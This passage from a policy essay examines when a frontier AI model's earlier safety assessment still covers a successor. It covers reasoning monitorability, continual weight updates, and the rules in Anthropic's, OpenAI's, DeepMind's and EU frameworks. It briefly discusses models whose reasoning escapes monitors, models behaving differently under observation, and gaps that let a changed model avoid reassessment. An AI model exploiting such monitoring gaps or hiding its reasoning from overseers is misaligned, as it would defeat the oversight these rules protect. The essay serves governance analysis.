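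Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards written reasoning for being informative about the model's output. The stage improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because training had compressed it. This fits Pope's view that such problems are ordinary engineering. Informative text might not be enough for a model that reasons internally, though, because the text could predict the answer very well and still leave out how the model reached it.

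### Learning during use

A leading model's weights normally stay fixed while customers use it, and the system around it stores memories as text notes. Taylor and colleagues say future systems might instead store memories as lists of numbers, or keep updating their weights between sessions.

One cheap way to update a model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a large table of weights W, the developer adds a correction made of two thin tables:

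W′ = W + BA.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. A commenter on another of Byrnes's essays, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, points to Doc-to-LoRA, a February 2026 method from the company Sakana AI that turns a document into such an update.

The change to the network is small, but it means a lab can no longer assume that customers are using the model it tested. After a week of learning, a million customers might have a million slightly different models. Suppose that one daily update in a thousand introduces a serious fault, and nothing removes it. A copy that passed every test at release would have a 31% chance of being faulty after a year (1 − 0.999³⁶⁵). More tests on the original weights wouldn't reduce that chance.

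A test that finds the model can't do something dangerous would also go out of date because, as Byrnes points out, the system might fail the test and work out the answer later. Investigators who now read a system's notes after an accident would find numbers instead of text. The weights might also have changed since the accident, in which case investigators would need saved copies to examine the ones that caused it.

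Supervision by another AI would also become harder. Byrnes imagines a system that has spent six months planning a company. A supervisor that hasn't learned the same things can't judge a single decision in isolation, so checking even a small sample of its decisions could take nearly as much work as redoing the project.

Learning during use also has a safety benefit. If the system keeps receiving a reward signal, it can correct a bad habit soon after it appears. Byrnes makes two exceptions: actions that nobody can undo, and experiences that the system deliberately avoids, as a person might refuse to try an addictive drug. A takeover could not be undone, so this benefit applies mostly to everyday faults.

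A lab could recover some of the lost evidence by testing the learning process. It could let many copies learn from realistic work for several months, then check how often they go wrong. The results would carry over to customers who teach the system similar things. According to Taylor and colleagues, systems in May 2026 still kept their memories in text. No public evidence shows that a leading model has since begun to update its weights as customers use it.

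### A large change and a small one

Byrnes's method would change nearly everything about how developers build a leading model, including the source of its goals and the amount of hardware it needs. If his account is right, all four danger premises would still hold.

Looping a transformer's layers is a minor change by comparison. The lab can keep the same kinds of parts, training text and training objective, and the premises of the danger argument still hold. Yet the change could defeat a reassurance argument that depends on the model having to write its plans down. Extra compute can weaken that argument even without a redesign. A small architectural change can therefore be enough to defeat a reassurance argument, even though the danger argument can survive a very large one.

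## Rules for deciding when an old safety assessment covers a new model

A small redesign or a longer training run can undermine an old safety argument, but developers don't have time to repeat every test after every change. So companies and regulators have written rules for when an old assessment still covers a new model. Each rule specifies what to compare, how large a difference matters, and who decides.

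A hypothetical example makes the rules easier to compare. A lab trained model A with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and assessed it fully. It then trained model B from scratch with the same architecture, 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and training algorithms that are twice as efficient, so B has 1.5 × 2 = 3 times A's effective compute. A threefold increase used to take the lab twelve months, but this one took four.

### Multiples of effective compute

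Early rules used numerical thresholds to decide when a model needed new tests. In the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to test a model whenever its effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training after pretraining). Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

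OpenAI would have tested B because three is above its limit of two. Google DeepMind would have tested it because four months is above its limit of three. Anthropic would have run a preliminary check, found that B had reached neither of its limits, and could have stopped there. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, could still have ordered a full assessment.

B avoids a full assessment under Anthropic's old rule only because the lab worked fast. At the old pace, B would have arrived a year after A, past the six-month limit. If effective compute grows steadily, it increases by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, every six months at the old pace. At the new pace, it reaches the fourfold limit after about five months, before the six-month limit applies. So when research speeds up threefold, full assessments come only slightly more often, and the models change much more between them.

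Anthropic counted fine-tuning in calendar months because it had no measure of how much the fine-tuning helped. Months are a tolerable substitute while each month of work produces about the same improvement, but they become less reliable as research accelerates, which is when a lab most needs the rule.

The fourfold limit applied to effective compute, which Anthropic measured by performance on relevant tasks, such as coding and science. The limit therefore covered better algorithms as well as more compute, but it could miss a change in what a model tends to do if its scores stayed the same.

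The rule guarded well against gradual change because Anthropic compared each model with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, not with its immediate predecessor. A lab could skip the assessment after one moderate increase in effective compute, but not after a long series of them. If the lab followed B with a model C that had three times B's effective compute, C would have nine times A's and would need a comprehensive assessment.

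Anthropic set the time limit at three months in 2023 and lengthened it to six in 2024 because the shorter interval made teams rush through frequent evaluations instead of improving their methods. Anthropic (2026) also admits in the policy's version history that one round of evaluations finished three days late. The company dropped an earlier plan for a sixfold safety margin because its techniques could not confidently predict how far a model was from a dangerous level. Nobody had a scientific basis for the exact multiples, which may be why three companies chose different multiples of 2, 4 and 6.

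### Anthropic's turn to judgement

Anthropic dropped the fourfold limit in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) explained that fixed capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

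The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, from July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as the newest on 2 December. Under this policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If a model in internal use poses certain risks that significantly exceed those of earlier models, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis.

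The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees Anthropic. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It would therefore have to include B in a Risk Report eventually, but could treat it as a variant of A.

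If the lab releases B just after the date that one report covers, the next report might not appear for six months, and model C would be out after four. Readers would then get the regular assessment of B when it was no longer the lab's best model, unless the lab had judged B different enough to need a separate analysis.

Anthropic has also changed what happens when it is unsure whether a model is safe. Under version 2.2, if it could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and apply stricter safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy also committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.4 keeps a demanding standard mostly as a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful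 developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on.

A flexible rule does let Anthropic consider factors that a multiple leaves out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across all situations. Part of the argument relies on experience with earlier models, which applies only if the new ones are similar. The rest draws on experiments with deliberately bad training, the specific training the new models received, and direct tests of them. One limitation Anthropic lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

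According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a specified scope. Setting the scope in advance has an advantage over deciding case by case, because the company commits itself before it has a finished model that it wants to sell.

### OpenAI's framework

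Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI evaluates every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent, even one for internal use, that substantially extends what AI can do. A doubling of effective compute no longer triggers a new evaluation. Incremental updates and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones need a new evaluation if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. An existing model also needs one if OpenAI changes the conditions of its use so much that the old reports no longer reasonably apply, for instance by releasing its weights.

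The last condition is useful because a model can become riskier without further training, which the compute multiples would not detect. In terms of the transport formula, OpenAI is checking for changes in the mix of tasks and users as well as in the model.

Under this framework, OpenAI would test B as a new frontier model. If it called B an incremental update, it would have to judge whether B was more capable than expected, and a lab used to large gains can count another large gain as expected. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

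OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists clearer operational guidance as one aim of the update. OpenAI had also built automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent model improvements, and reserved slower expert studies for cases that need them. Fast tests can help safety assessments keep pace with fast research, but only for faults that those tests can detect.

The framework led to a quick decision in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of evaluations and expert judgement. OpenAI did not need to know how much effective compute separated Astra from earlier models.

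### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so it covers both A and B. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's duties. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that explains how its practices fit the Code and California's law on frontier AI.

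The Code's safety chapter lets a developer do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The reference model is normally one that has gone through the full process of assessment, and the developer must know it well. The new model must then meet three conditions for each kind of risk:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause harm.
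- The model scores no higher than the reference model on suitable light-weight benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or the tools the model can use that could foreseeably raise the risk.

The developer makes this judgement and reports it to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises compliance. A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluation, for example. The exemption follows the principle of proportionality, under which a developer should put more effort into models that pose more risk.

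B almost certainly fails the second condition, because three times the effective compute will raise at least some scores by more than a trivial amount. Even if B scored no higher than A, the lab would still have to consider B's tendencies and safeguards, so the Code requires the broadest comparison of the rules here.

But the third condition partly depends on which differences the developer knows about. A lab that never looks for a change in how its model behaves under observation won't know of one. Trott found a similar weakness in assuming that a result carries over until someone has a specific reason for doubt. The Code requires a margin for uncertainty, which helps, but the size of that margin is also a matter of judgement.

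The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a separate criterion for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The aim is to catch changes large enough to alter a model's abilities or risks, without burdening every business that fine-tunes one. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy, but a company can calculate it before training.

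This criterion uses raw compute, so it ignores the doubling in efficiency. It also depends on who does the training, so two identical sets of weights could have different legal status. Suppose a company makes B by training A for another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the compute used to train A, instead of starting from scratch. If the company did not develop A, it would become the provider of a new model. If it did develop A, the Commission would regard B as the same model at a later stage of its life, though the company would still have to update its assessment if the risks had materially changed.

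California's 2025 law requires a public report for a new or substantially modified frontier model, but defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. B would not count as a frontier model, even though its effective compute relative to A is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Where the rules disagree

The table applies each rule to B as the lab first made it, from scratch and for public release.

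| Rule | What it compares | Who decides | Result for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Effective compute and major algorithmic advances | OpenAI | New tests |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Effective compute and months of fine-tuning | Google DeepMind | New tests |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Effective compute and months of fine-tuning | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No full assessment required |
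| Anthropic, 2026 | Overall capability, or risk for internal models | The same two people | A place in the next Risk Report, and a separate analysis if B is "significantly more capable" |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Capability and conditions of use | OpenAI's leadership, on its advisory group's recommendation | New tests |
| EU Code of Practice | Ways of causing harm, benchmark scores, design, tendencies and safeguards | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | Full assessment |
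| Commission guidelines | Raw compute, and who did the training | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | A new model, because of the new pretraining run |

How the rules rank in strictness depends on the case. Suppose a looped version of A scores the same on every benchmark but does more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. Under Anthropic's 2025 rule, it needs no full assessment for the first six months, because its effective compute has not grown. Under the 2026 policy, a public release doesn't require a separate analysis either, because the model is not more capable, but internal use might, because there the company compares risks. Under the European Code, the developer could not rely on A's assessment, because the looped design is a known difference that could foreseeably raise the risk.

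If a new model is much more capable than A but has the same tendencies, every capability rule would require new tests. This is reasonable because the same fault does more damage in a stronger system. Tests of tendencies are still necessary because tendencies can change a great deal between releases. Anthropic's sandbox results for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 show that an old figure can be badly wrong even when the new model behaves better.

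A sensible rule would probably use compute as an automatic trigger for a new assessment and a broader comparison to decide what to test. A compute limit is hard for developers to dispute, and a lab can check it during training. But staying below the limit doesn't establish that a new model is like the old one, so the new model should still need some check of its behaviour, its monitoring and its conditions of use. The European Code comes closest to this rule, but its benchmark condition works only if there are good benchmarks for the tendencies that matter.

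### Thresholds for research speed

Anthropic and OpenAI treat very fast progress as a danger sign in itself, but B's faster development is not a reason to distrust A's assessment under any of the comparisons in the table.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates research. One way to meet it is if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI. The doubling applies to the exponent, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubled progress means it grows 81-fold (9²). The lab that made B used to achieve a threefold increase in a year. At its new pace, it would achieve a 27-fold increase (3³), which is more than the ninefold increase that doubling requires.

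The threshold also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. If the lab made B quickly because it had hired more people and bought more chips, it would not reach the threshold, even though the outside world would have just as little time to react as if AI had done the work. Anthropic set these conditions because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a different problem from a shortage of time for checks.

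OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement is higher than Anthropic's. One of its criteria is that a model makes a generation of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this lasts for several months. B took a third of the usual time. If AI caused the speed-up, the lab might cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Such thresholds are hard to apply because the measurements arrive late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's public offering. In October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In November, it added that this had already happened. Its August Risk Report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the report's private version, though most of the relevant researchers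 at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. The next day, it announced in the prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the first judgement is about a model and the second is about where research is heading. Acting on a forecast avoids waiting for late data, but Anthropic has not published enough of the forecast for outsiders to check it.

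When a model meets the threshold, Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine any Risk Report that covers it if the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for problems. Meeting the threshold does not automatically cancel an older assessment or shorten the three to six months between reports.

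Anthropic has begun to limit the speed of its AI development more directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive argues that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry has to slow down enough to steer. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

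Fourteen days is shorter than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants in law and the 30 that Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report. It is about 11% of the four months that B took. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a crucial level of capability, so the waits would add up to 84 days.

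The commitment also runs for a fixed time, whether or not anyone has finished assessing the model. A rule that extended the wait until the assessment was complete would adapt better to the speed of research, but it would give the company a reason to keep assessments short. Anthropic may soon go further. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy framework on the pace of development, because rules about releasing dangerous models may not be enough without a rule about the speed of research.
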